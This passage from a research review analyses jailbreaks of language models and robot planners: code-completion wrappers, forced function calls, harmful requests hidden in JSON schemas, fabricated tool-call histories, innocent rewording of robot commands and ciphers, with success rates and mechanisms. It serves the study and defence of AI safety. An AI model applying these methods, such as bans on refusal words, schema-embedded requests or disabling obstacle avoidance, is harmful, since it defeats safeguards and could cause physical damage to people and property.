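PAIR is the most useful comparison for judging the format because it used the same attacking model, judge and limit of five tries as CodeMimicry. PAIR's prose attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average, compared with 96% for CodeMimicry's attacks in code. But PAIR did not have CodeMimicry's wrapper, so the difference is not due to code alone. CodeMimicry's lead over CodeChameleon is partly due to retries, since its first attempts succeeded 75.5% of the time, compared with 85% for CodeChameleon's fixed template.

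The choice of programming language made almost no difference to CodeMimicry, which succeeded on 98% of requests in Python, Julia and Java and on 96% in Go, a gap of one request. Liang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in code completion generally. However, they ran this test only on Llama 3.3 70B, which PAIR had already jailbroken 90% of the time in prose, so there was little room for a difference to appear. Ren and colleagues had found a large difference on a more resistant model. Switching CodeAttack from Python to Go raised its success rate against Claude 2 from 24% to 74%. They attributed this to Go's smaller share of the code that models learn from, but CodeMimicry needed slightly more tries in Go than in Python, which does not support that explanation.

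### Retests and newer models

Other teams have retested CodeAttack and got quite different figures. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) allowed 36 tries per request and counted the attack as successful if any try worked. CodeAttack reached 97% on GPT-4o and 24% on Claude Sonnet 4, while the plain requests, also tried 36 times each, reached 8% and 6%. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested what appears to be the same attack on ten models and found success rates from 28% to 80%. Its rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 40%, twice the figure in the table. The studies used different requests, judges and numbers of tries, but they show that CodeAttack still works on many models.

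None of the eight models in the CodeMimicry study was among the newest when the study appeared, and the most recent date from 2025. Luo and Han left the leading commercial models out of their own study partly because attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested fixed disguises such as Base64, ciphers and role-play, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. The attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. The best attack that revised its own prompts succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively.

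Franco did not test code completion. Fixed templates such as CodeAttack would probably do badly on these models. CodeMimicry is an adaptive attack, so it may still succeed sometimes, but a rate near 96% would be surprising.

### How much the code contributes

Liang and colleagues varied the text around the code while attacking GPT-4o, and the results complicate their own explanation.

| Text around the code | Success on GPT-4o |
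|---|---|
| Full wrapper | 90% |
| Full wrapper, reworded | 72% |
| Full wrapper without the ban on refusal words | 32% |
| A one-line request to complete the code | 40% |
| None | 36% |

The last three figures represent 16, 20 and 18 successes out of 50 requests, so they are effectively the same. Removing the ban on refusal words lowered the attack's success rate by 58 percentage points, leaving it no better than the bare code. Without the ban, the rest of the wrapper, including its demand for detailed steps, made no visible difference.

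Bare code still succeeded on about a third of the requests, compared with 7% or 8% for the plain requests that Luo and Han sent to GPT-4o. The format can't explain the whole difference, because the attacking model also describes the harmful act in innocent terms, which it could do equally well in prose. PAIR does this, and it succeeded on 32% of the same requests with the same model. Without the ban, there is little sign that code worked better on GPT-4o than carefully reworded prose.

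The ban has some effect even without code. It closely resembles an attack by Wei and colleagues that forbade the usual wording of refusals, which Luo and Han retested in prose. GPT-4o complied with 38% of the requests in at least one of five tries, against 7% without the ban. If code alone succeeds 36% of the time, the ban alone succeeds 38% of the time, and the two work independently, together they would succeed about 60% of the time (1 − 0.64 × 0.62), but the full attack reached 90%. This comparison is rough because it mixes two studies, but it suggests that code and the ban strengthen each other. That would make sense if a model asked for code has few natural ways to refuse and the ban removes most of them.

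Competing objectives therefore seem to account for much of the effect on GPT-4o. Part of the 58-point drop could also come from the scoring, because the forbidden words are common in warnings as well as refusals, and an answer with a warning may be less likely to score 10.

Code may matter more for Claude Sonnet 4 than for GPT-4o. In Luo and Han's prose test, the ban raised the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 only from 5% to 8%, yet CodeMimicry succeeded on 90% of requests. The CodeMimicry paper varied the wrapper only on GPT-4o, so its results cannot show whether code made the difference.

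In a further test, the team deleted all comments and descriptive text from the code before the target model saw it. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 20% on GPT-4o, from 96% to 22% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 98% to 26% on Llama 3.3 70B, which shows that the attack works mostly through English sentences placed inside a program. The success rate of CodeChameleon, which keeps its scrambled request in the working part of the code, fell less, to between 34% and 58%.

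Robot developers could not always block harmful requests by deleting comments from the code given to the model. In *Code as Policies*, the user's instruction reaches the model as a comment, so deleting comments would delete the task.

The harmful content in the answers is often in English too. The wrapper is a request for a program that prints detailed steps, and 97.1% of the programs from successful attacks ran correctly, but a program that only displays text can run correctly. A robot program for the vase would call primitives that move the arm and would contain no harmful sentences. CodeMimicry shows that models will write forbidden explanations inside code, which is weaker evidence that they will write harmful sequences of ordinary commands.

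Readable code may also get around reasoning, a defence that works against ciphers. Reasoning helped against Rivasseau's ciphers because the models first translated the request into plain English, but a request in code is already in plain English. CodeMimicry succeeded on 92% of requests against a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-8B. This is weak evidence, because PAIR also succeeded on 82%, which suggests that the model refuses poorly in general.

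### What happens inside the model

Liang and colleagues call their explanation "safety generalization lag", meaning that refusal training in ordinary language has not carried over to code. This is mismatched generalization in one format, and Ren and colleagues argued much the same in 2024. To look for this lag directly, the CodeMimicry team compared the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 50 code prompts that had jailbroken it, 50 that it had refused and 50 harmless code-completion requests.

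Activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model begins its answer, overlapped in the early layers for refused prompts, successful prompts and harmless code. From layer 16, about halfway through the model, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the successful ones stayed mixed with the harmless code.

The team then computed a refusal direction for code at each layer by applying Arditi and colleagues' subtraction to the refused prompts and the harmless code. They scored these two groups and the successful jailbreaks by how far each group's average activation lies along that direction. The refused prompts scored high and the harmless code scored low. The successful jailbreaks scored close to the harmless code at every layer.

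The team built the direction from the difference between refused and harmless prompts, so those two groups were certain to separate along it. The only finding is the position of the successful prompts, which is not very surprising. At the last token the model is about to start either a refusal or a program, and both the successful and the harmless prompts lead to a program.

The result also does not show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway, because the CodeMimicry analysis did not measure harmfulness separately from refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, so a prompt could produce a clear signal of harm and still score low for refusal.

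The team got stronger evidence by changing the activations while the model answered. When they added a multiple of the difference in activations between refused and successful prompts, the model began to refuse jailbreaks that it had answered before. Subtracting the difference made it complete harmful code that it had refused. The effect was largest near layer 16. This suggests that the difference helps to control whether the model refuses, as the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues does for prose. The team did not check whether the direction from prose also works on code, which would test more directly whether refusal carries over.

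Evidence from one model with 8 billion parameters would be a poor guide to GPT-4o or Claude, but the team repeated both analyses on Llama 3.1 70B, with 27 refused prompts instead of 50, and found the same pattern. The effect was strongest near layer 40. The result therefore doesn't depend on the smaller model's size, but both models come from Meta's Llama family, and outside researchers can't inspect the activations of the commercial models in the same way.

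The simplest version of the explanation does not account for the refused prompts, which were also code produced by the same attack. Refusal training must therefore work on code to some extent, and something other than the format must determine which prompts get through, perhaps how openly the comments describe the harm.

Adding code to the refusal training only partly worked. The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 500 CodeMimicry prompts made from 50 harmful requests, together with 100 harmless code samples. On 50 new requests, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 62%. We might expect a larger drop if a shortage of such examples were the only cause, but 50 underlying requests may be too few for the model to learn a general rule.

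## Function calls, JSON and output formats that leave no room to refuse

A model that receives a harmful request as an unfinished program can still stop and refuse in prose. Some robot planners may not have that option, because the software around the model accepts only a function call or a JSON object and can force the model to produce one. If such a planner issues a harmful command, the model may never have learned to refuse in this format, which would call for different training, or the format may have made refusal impossible, which would call for a different interface.

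### How function calling works

*The Dark Side of Function Calling* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) divides function calling into four steps. A user or developer sends the model a prompt and a list of functions, with a description of each function and its arguments. The model chooses a function and writes values for the arguments. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result. The model uses the result to write its final reply. With a robot arm, the harm would occur when the function runs, before the model writes that reply.

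In automatic mode, the model decides whether to call a function, so it can refuse in prose. A developer can also force the model to call a function, either a specific one or any of the available functions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered forced calls in 2024.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding guarantees valid arguments, which forcing a call alone does not. The developer supplies a schema, which defines the fields an output must have and the values each may take. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works out, before each token, which tokens could continue a valid output and blocks the rest. The model then picks from those that remain. If the model gives token v a score z(v) and A is the set of allowed tokens, the probability of an allowed token v becomes exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over all u in A.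 Every other token gets a probability of zero. The token that ends the output stays blocked until the output is complete.

A schema for the robot arm might require exactly three fields:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| `action` | `push` or `grasp` |
| `object` | `vase` or `book` |
| `distance_cm` | A whole number from 5 to 50 |

A model that reads "Push my neighbour's vase off the shelf" might give a 95% probability to "I", the start of "I'm sorry", and 1% to an opening brace. Only the brace can begin a valid output, so its probability rises to 100%. The same thing happens at every later step where the model's most likely token would break off the command. The model could choose the book instead of the vase, or the shortest distance, but every valid output moves the arm, and the controller can't distinguish a choice meant to limit the harm from an ordinary command. Adding `none`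 to the list of actions would be enough to make refusal possible.

Constrained decoding is now standard. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation says that it guarantees responses that fit the schema, and Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes a strict setting that applies the same guarantee to function-call arguments.

A provider can also let the model refuse outside the schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide lists software-detectable refusals among the feature's benefits, and Anthropic marks a refusal with a dedicated stop reason. But the signal is not always reliable. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, a user reported that the model could put an apology in a text field, but when the schema had only an integer field, it returned 0 with no refusal signal. A robot controller would treat that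 0 as an ordinary value.

### The 2024 function-calling study

Wu and colleagues invented a function for writing fiction. Its description contained a harmful request, and its one argument had to contain the answer. The model wrote the harmful text in the argument, so the function did not have to do anything. They forced six models to call it for 50 AdvBench requests, trying up to five versions of each, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The attack success rate ranged from 86% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 100% on three models. With one version per request, it ranged from 58% to 98%.

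They proposed three causes: models had received less refusal training for function calls than for chat, users could force a call, and the companies' safety filters did not check the arguments of function calls. To test the first cause, they pasted the function's definition into an ordinary chat message. To test the second, they switched from forced to automatic calls. They also tested a defence, in which they kept the forced call but used the function's description to tell the model to put an apology in the argument if the function was harmful.

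| Model | Forced call | Automatic call | Same text in chat | Forced call, apology allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 2% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 32% | 4% | 0% |

Wu and colleagues took the low attack success rates in chat as evidence of weaker refusal training for function calls. But in chat the model was also no longer forced to make a call, so this comparison can't separate the effect of weaker training from the effect of forcing. Comparing automatic calls with chat is more informative, because the model can decline in both. The attack succeeded 34 percentage points more often with automatic calls than in chat on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28 points more often on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggests that their refusals carried over poorly to function calls. On GPT-4o it succeeded 10 points less often with automatic calls, so almost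 all of its success on that model depended on forcing the call.

The last column shows that the models could still refuse when forced to call the function. Because the argument was free text, they could write an apology there, but they rarely did until told to. The original description encouraged them to comply by asking for an opening phrase of agreement, a technique Wei and colleagues had used to create competing objectives. The position of the safety instruction also mattered. When it was at the end of the user's prompt instead of in the function's description, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was still 50%.

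The evidence that function calls lacked filters came from Gemini, whose filter stopped 34% and 30% of requests in two other attacks but none of those made through function calls. The missing filter explains why nothing caught the harmful answers, but not why the model wrote them.

### Requests hidden in the schema

In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmful requests placed in the prompt, which they call the data plane, from those placed in the schema, which they call the control plane. A schema can restrict a field to a list of permitted values, and if the list has only one entry, the model has to write it. An attacker could therefore prompt the model only to fill in a form, and put the sentence about the neighbour's vase in the schema as the only permitted value of one field. Constrained decoding would make the model write that sentence and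 then a fixed phrase of agreement, before it continues in a free-text field.

A check on the prompt misses harmful requests placed in the schema because the prompt itself contains nothing harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield, a defence that examines how a model processes its prompt, on Llama-3.1-8B. JBShield cut the success rate of one prompt-based attack from 65.9% to 0%, but when the team put the requests in the schema, the rate was 74.1% with or without JBShield.

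The checker, Llama Guard 3, is a small model that flags harmful text. It caught most of these attacks when it checked the schema as well, so the team also tried splitting the request between the schema and the prompt. The schema holds a list of ordinary words, and the prompt indicates which ones to combine. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench.

| Model | Plain request | Request in schema | Request in schema, schema checked | Split request | Split request, schema checked |
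|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.1% | 99.0% | 3.4% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 95.8% | 3.3% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | – | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | – | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | – | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | – | – | 98.3% | 96.6% |

Having GPT-4o read the prompt and schema together helped only a little. It detected 24.2% of the split requests, and the attack still succeeded on GPT-4o 75.8% of the time. When the prompt and schema arrived in separate messages, GPT-4o detected 5.3%.

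The study left out Claude because Anthropic's public API did not offer schema-constrained output, so the results above don't show how Claude would do. Anthropic has since added the feature, and *ExtractBench* (2026) used all three companies' versions of it.

The split attack is partly a cipher, because the model has to reassemble the request before it can answer. On Llama 3 8B it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 84% when the whole request was in the schema. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rate to the model's limited reasoning ability. We therefore can't tell from the high rates on stronger models how much of the success came from the blocked tokens and how much from the disguise.

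A case study of one open model, Phi-3.5-MoE, comes closer to isolating the effects of the format. When asked directly, the model was almost certain to begin with a refusal. The JSON format alone cut that probability by about half. Once the schema forced the request and a phrase of agreement into the output, direct refusals disappeared, but harmless continuations were still likely. Harmful continuations became the most likely only after the researchers added a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation.

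These attacks require someone who can write the schema, which a robot's ordinary user usually can't do. However, a developer could accidentally write a schema that leaves no room to refuse, like the one for the vase, and a harmful request in plain words might then succeed.

### When earlier calls become part of the attack

An application that calls functions repeatedly sends the model a growing record of earlier calls, results and error messages. *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) showed that an attacker with developer access can fabricate this record. The attack presents harmful text as test data for a content-moderation system and refusals as errors to correct. Across six commercial models and 50 requests, it succeeded 99.7% of the time and needed fewer than 1.5 queries on average.

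The model could refuse in prose at every turn. To find out what made the attack work, Liu and colleagues removed the function calls, the accumulated history or both, and kept the rest.

| | Without accumulated history | With accumulated history |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 42% | 70% |
| Function calling | 92% | 99.7% |

Function calling raised the attack's success rate more than the history did. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack never succeeded in ordinary conversation, even with the history, but it succeeded 88% of the time with function calling and without the history.

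The format may not be the only reason. Liu and colleagues found that in one open model, Qwen3.5-9B, function definitions go into the system part of the prompt, alongside the safety rules. The model may follow text there more readily than the same text in a user's message. It is unknown whether commercial models arrange their input the same way.

The team also repeated the 2024 attack on newer models, using two sets of requests. With GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 48% of the first set and 59% of the second. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26% and 5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied with 98% of each set, so not every newer model had improved.

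### Unable to refuse or not trained to

Liu and colleagues' comparison supports the idea that refusal does not carry over well to function calls, because the model complied more often when it could call a function, even though the format left it free to refuse. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found further support in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests in conversation and with tools available. When the instructions told the models to call a tool, refusal rates fell by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Part of the fall appeared when the models could see the tools but the instructions still asked for an answer in prose.

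Rodríguez and colleagues found the direction in each model's activations that separated harmful from harmless requests in conversation. When tools were present, this direction still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones 76% to 91% of the time, so the models still represented the difference. But a request had to score as more harmful than in conversation before the models refused it. The experiment can't identify which stage of training was responsible. Possible causes include a lack of refusal examples with tools and training that rewards tool use. The team used a judge to score conversations but checked only for the relevant function call in the tool tests, so some of the gap between the two may come from the scoring.

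Training models to refuse in prose partly carries over to tool calls. The training data in *Before Retrieval Begins* contained no tool calls, yet the training reduced harmful calls in the models that still used tools for harmless requests. Before training, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) also found models that refused in words but made the call anyway.

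There is less evidence that a format can make refusal impossible. By definition, a model under constrained decoding can't refuse if no valid output is a refusal, as in the vase schema. But the attacks of Wu, Zhang, Liu and their colleagues all needed a text field for the harmful answer, and a model can also write a refusal there. Training still mattered in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A version of Llama 3 8B trained further to interrupt harmful answers complied with 32% of the requests placed in the schema, compared with 84% for the ordinary version. A robot command needs no text field, so a robot's schema can rule out refusal more completely than any of these attacks did. BadRobot's JSON plan does include a spoken reply, though, which a model could use to refuse.

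Multiple-choice questions are closer to the task of a planner that picks from a fixed list of actions. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions, each with four harmful answers, and asked models to choose one and explain why. They then added a fifth option, "I refuse to answer". No tokens were blocked, so the models could always ignore the options and refuse in their own words. The test therefore measures the effect of listing refusal as an option.

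| Model | Four harmful options | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o could evidently refuse these questions, but often didn't unless refusal was a listed option. Llama-3.1-8B chose that option only 2% of the time. Fine-tuning it on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions with normal answers cut the attack success rate on 60 new questions from 65% to 0%, and it still answered all the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues had earlier trained it on the refusals alone, which made it refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too. This was a small pilot on one model, but it suggests that Llama mainly lacked suitable training.

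The distinction matters for any robot controller that accepts only valid commands. With the vase schema, further refusal training can't produce a refusal, because the software leaves the model no way to express one. The developer would have to add a `none` action or a separate stop signal and make sure the controller obeys it. That may be enough for a model like GPT-4o, but one like Llama-3.1-8B would also need training to use the new option. Testers could not tell the two models apart with the original schema, since both would have to issue a command. Running the same requests with and without a `none` action would show whether the model declines when it can.

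If a controller instead checks commands after the model has written them, the robot stays still when the model refuses in prose, as in ProgPrompt. But software often asks the model again when its output is invalid, which treats a refusal as an error, much as Liu and colleagues' fabricated history does. If a model had a 10% chance of complying on each independent try, the chance of at least one harmful command in ten tries would be about 65%.

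## Robot tasks disguised as API code, low-level steps and innocent wording

The vase schema gives a planner no valid way to decline. The planners in the best-known robot attacks, however, could refuse in words and usually did when someone asked plainly for something harmful. They complied once the attacker changed how the request was written. These experiments are the closest robot counterparts to the text jailbreaks, although few of them changed only the format.

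### Bare movements and API code on a robot dog

Robey and colleagues tested several ways of disguising harmful requests on the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that passes spoken commands to GPT-3.5. They tried seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or entering a forbidden zone, five times each with every kind of prompt. They ran most of the same attacks on the Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner.

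| Prompt | Go2 | Jackal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3/35 | 1/35 |
| Bare movements, after a refusal | 34/35 | 32/35 |
| Direct request inside a jailbreak template | 31/35 | 30/35 |
| Code calling the robot's primitives, inside the same template | 35/35 | – |
| PAIR, the prose attack designed for chatbots | 17/35 | 5/35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35/35 | 35/35 |

For the bare movements, the team first made the direct request, which the robot refused, and then asked again with fewer details. With the vase, the first request would mention the neighbour's vase and describe the arm sweep that knocks it down, and the second would ask only for the sweep. In the paper's example, the direct request already spelled out the movements, so the follow-up only removed words. On the robot dog, the success rate rose from 9% to 97% without any code, role-play or argument.

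The conversation still contained the original request and the refusal, so the planner had been told what the movements were for. The first section's suggestion that a planner following dictated movements may lack the facts it needs to refuse therefore does not explain this result. Refusal training evidently taught both models to decline the description of the harm but not the movements that would cause it, which looks like mismatched generalization.

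A user who is refused and then asks the dog to walk forward may simply have given up on the first idea, and a robot that refused to walk for the rest of the conversation would be of little use. The dog would almost certainly walk forward for anyone who asked, so the 97% may largely measure how reliably it obeys ordinary commands. A useful control would make the same follow-up request after a harmless first request, to test whether the harmful one makes the robot any less likely to comply.

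The code attack used the robot dog's own interface. The dog's system prompt, which the team got it to repeat, lists 24 Python functions that can be combined to carry out all seven tasks. The team wrote these combinations and read them to the robot inside the template, a fixed text that is written to look like a new system prompt and tells the robot to give a second, obedient answer. The perfect score therefore does not isolate the effect of code. The template without code had already succeeded in 31 of 35 attempts, so the code added at most four successes. If code made no difference, all four failures would occur in the attempts without code about 6% of the time by chance. Even this figure overstates the evidence for an effect, because the 35 attempts are repeats of only seven tasks.

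The code attack did expose a separate weakness. One of the available functions switches off obstacle avoidance, and the team used it to make the dog walk into whatever stood in its path. A protection does not help against a jailbroken planner if the planner can turn it off.

The Go2 resisted 32 of 35 direct requests and the Jackal 34 of 35, so refusal training did reach robot commands when the wording made the harm explicit. This suggests a narrower conclusion than that of Robey and colleagues, who describe robots controlled by language models as "fundamentally unaligned", even without an adversary.

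### An apology beside a list of actions

Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo could apologise in the speech field of BadRobot's JSON plans and still put the harmful action in the action field. Their safety misalignment attack exploits this by adding to the harmful command a sentence that asks for structured output with a complete and accurate action. They tested it on 277 harmful commands in seven categories, including physical harm, privacy violations and sabotage. With GPT-4-turbo as the planner, 25% of the plain commands led to harmful actions, and the added sentence raised this to 66%.

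Zhang and colleagues think that models scrutinise code-like outputs less than ordinary language. They point out that safety training consists mostly of natural language, that models understand the meaning of language better than the meaning of code, and that "safe" code is hard to define. Ren and colleagues gave a similar explanation for attacks on chatbots.

The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, because the plain commands went through the same JSON interface. The 41-point increase came from an instruction to fill in the format completely. That looks more like competing objectives, as when Wei and colleagues told a chatbot to begin with a phrase of agreement. The format may have contributed to the 25% rate for plain commands, but measuring this would require the same commands with answers in prose. The 66% also counts every harmful action, with or without an apology, so it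 is not the rate at which the planner's words contradicted its actions.

Results from other models give the explanation some indirect support. The success rate of BadRobot's role-play attack fell from 88% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 45% on GPT-4o, while that of its safety misalignment attack fell only from 75% to 54%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies had patched role-play but done less about code-like answers. That is plausible, although the two models differ in many other ways.

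The team also attacked planners that write programs. On ten harmful commands in a simulated version of *Code as Policies*, their attacks succeeded on average 60 percentage points more often than plain requests. For ProgPrompt, which takes its task as a function name, they used names that stated the harm openly, such as one for throwing away another person's phone, and again reported high success rates. These names resemble the unfinished vase function, but the attacker did not have to introduce the format because ProgPrompt uses it for every task.

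### Innocent wording

BadRobot's "conceptual deception" attack uses a language model to reword a harmful command so that it sounds innocent but leads to the same physical result. "Push my neighbour's vase off the shelf" might become "Sweep the left end of the shelf clear." With GPT-4-turbo, the attack raised the success rate from 25% to 65%. Across five models, the rate ranged from 49% to 79%, making this the most consistent of BadRobot's three attacks.

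Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect world model, meaning that the planner fails to predict what its actions will cause. But some commands require more prediction than others. The reworded command in the paper's main example still mentions a poison and a person's mouth, so a model needs very little foresight to recognize the danger. The reworded vase command leaves out the vase, its owner and the fall, so a careful human assistant who could not see the shelf might obey it too. The 65% figure does not separate commands whose harm was still apparent from those where the rewording had removed the evidence.

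Conceptual deception changes the wording of a request but keeps it an ordinary sentence, yet it raises the success rate by 40 percentage points, about as much as the JSON instruction does. Bare movements and API code usually remove the alarming words too, so part of the apparent effect of a low-level format may come from the missing words. A fair test would compare the low-level format with an equally bland sentence.

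BadRobot also tested its attacks on two real robot arms, again with GPT-4-turbo, using five commands from each category. The arms carried out an average of 68.57% of the harmful commands under attack and 22.85% when asked plainly. The rate under attack is only slightly below the 71% average for the three attacks without a robot, so the plans mostly worked on real hardware. The arm trial combines the attacks into one average, so it does not show how well the reworded commands worked by themselves.

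Some harmful commands usually worked without a disguise. GPT-4-turbo produced the harmful action for 79% of plain sabotage commands, but for only 1% of plain commands involving pornography.

### When a successful jailbreak leaves the robot idle

If an unusual format were enough to defeat refusal, chatbot jailbreaks should also work on robots. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 of these prompts from online forums and similar sources, 20 for each of five strategies, and combined them with their own harmful robot commands. One strategy, "structured response", includes translation into Pig Latin and embedding a request in a program script.

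| Prompt to the planner | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Plain command | 25% |
| Virtual AI simulation | 14% |
| Disguised intent | 10% |
| Hybrid strategies | 7% |
| Role play | 3% |
| Structured response | 1% |

All five strategies did worse than asking plainly, and the structured-response prompts did worst. The system prompt tells the model that it controls a robot and must choose from certain actions, while the jailbreak gives it a different role or way to answer. Zhang and colleagues found that when a jailbreak succeeded, the model tended to drop its robot role. It might then write something harmful, but the arm had no actions to carry out. The poor results therefore do not mean that the planner detected the disguise.

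The earlier formula gives the success rate of a text attack as R × C, where C is the chance that the model complies with a command it has understood. An attack on a robot also depends on E, the chance that the output is a plan the robot can run and that the plan has the intended effect, so its success rate is R × C × E. For a chatbot, E is close to one because the harmful text is itself the result. A jailbreak copied from chatbots can raise C and still fail on a robot because it brings E close to zero.

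PAIR's results in the first table fit this account. According to Robey and colleagues, its prompts often asked for a story or a tutorial instead of movements, and the code it obtained could call functions that did not exist. They attribute its low score on the Jackal to errors in using the planner's interface. RoboPAIR therefore gives the attacking model a description of the robot's functions and examples of harmful actions. One model scores each answer for harm, and another scores it on whether every function in it exists. The attack stops when both scores reach 10 out of 10 or after ten rounds. These changes raised the success rate on the Go2 from 49% to 100%. The improvement probably reflects a higher E, but the attacking model's new instructions could also have raised C.

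Huang and colleagues explain in their robotics survey that a plan has to fit both the robot's functions and its physical limits, and that the robot often cannot execute a harmful-looking plan because it contains logical errors or calls invented functions. A judge that reads only the plan would count such a plan as a successful attack. POEX, a 2024 attack by Lu and colleagues, focuses on this problem.

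POEX searches for a short string of tokens that makes the planner produce a harmful plan the robot can execute. Wang, Wang and colleagues reproduced it in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) by adding ten tokens to the end of the command. They tuned the string on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model whose internal calculations can guide the search, and then sent it to a different planner. In a simulated household with GPT-4o as the planner, the intended harm occurred in 53.2% of attempts. Such strings would be awkward to use on a robot like the Go2, which accepts only speech.

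A low E protects only temporarily, much like a low R with ciphers. Developers want planners that call the right functions and respect the hardware's limits, and each improvement also makes a harmful plan more likely to run.

### Ciphers on simulated robots

At least two studies have tested ciphers on robot planners, both in simulation. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 attacks and baselines in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. The planner received a camera image and an instruction and returned a JSON plan, which software converted into calls to the simulator. GPT-4o judged whether each attack succeeded. The planner appears to have been Qwen3-VL, because that model's results in a separate test of several models are identical to the results of this comparison.

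| Attack | All harmful tasks | Destroying items |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 29% | 52% |
| Cipher | 68% | 83% |
| CodeChameleon | 55% | 62% |
| Translation into less common languages | 6% | 7% |
| RoboPAIR | 63% | 79% |
| Plain command, written in the scene | 57% | 75% |

The cipher raised the success rate from 29% for plain commands to 68%, slightly higher than the rate for RoboPAIR, which was designed for robots. CodeChameleon also worked well. The paper is inconsistent about the cipher's overall rate, which its text gives as 49%, but even that figure is well above 29%.

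These results seem to contradict BadRobot's 1% for structured-response prompts. The planner was newer and may have been better at decoding a request while still acting as a planner. The attacks also came mostly from a software toolkit for generating jailbreaks, not from forums. The measures may also differ, since a judge reading the response can count an attack as successful even if the plan would fail in the simulator. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

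It also does not show that the cipher alone made the attack succeed. The attack appears to be CipherChat, and the team says it kept the original settings. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, the ASCII cipher worked mainly when the prompt included harmful examples. A robot test with harmless examples would show whether the attack also depends on harmful examples when the model writes plans.

The last row of the table is a cleaner comparison because the wording of the plain harmful commands did not change. The team placed them in the camera image, like a notice on a wall, and the success rate rose from 29% to 57%. Refusal training apparently covered text in the image less well than text in the prompt. However, the planner had no spoken or typed instruction in this condition, so it may have treated the notice as its only task.

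The plain-command result is the most worrying one for the vase. The planner complied with 52% of plain commands to destroy items, so a user who wanted the vase broken would have had about an even chance just by asking. By comparison, it complied with 15% of plain commands to harm people or animals.

In the other study, *AGENTSAFE*, Liu, Ying and colleagues (2025) applied six chatbot jailbreaks, including CipherChat, to 1,350 hazardous household tasks. They scored refusal, planning and execution separately, so their results distinguish a planner that declines from one that agrees but writes an unusable plan. They report that the planners often failed to reject hazardous commands. Their system used a language model to translate each written plan into simulator commands. This translation could make a plan executable even if the attack had caused the planner to write it in the wrong format, so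 a low E may partly depend on how strict the surrounding software is.

There appears to be no published test of ciphers on a physical robot.

### Newer models and conflicting rankings

Recent models reject most harmful robot commands when the wording is plain. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 590 images with one harmful and one harmless instruction. Most of the images came from existing robotics and driving datasets. Each model had to answer "deny" if the instruction was malicious and "okay" if it was not.

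| Model | Harmful instructions rejected | Harmless instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 88.39% | 97.56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.71% | 97.09% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 95.99% | 95.87% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 96.24% | 99.49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.28% | 94.91% |

The models accepted most harmless instructions, so they were not rejecting everything. But the prompt told them to look for malicious requests, which a robot planner would not normally be told to do. They were also asked only for a verdict, so the results do not show whether they would withhold the actions if asked for a plan. Most of the five models are small, and stronger ones have since appeared.

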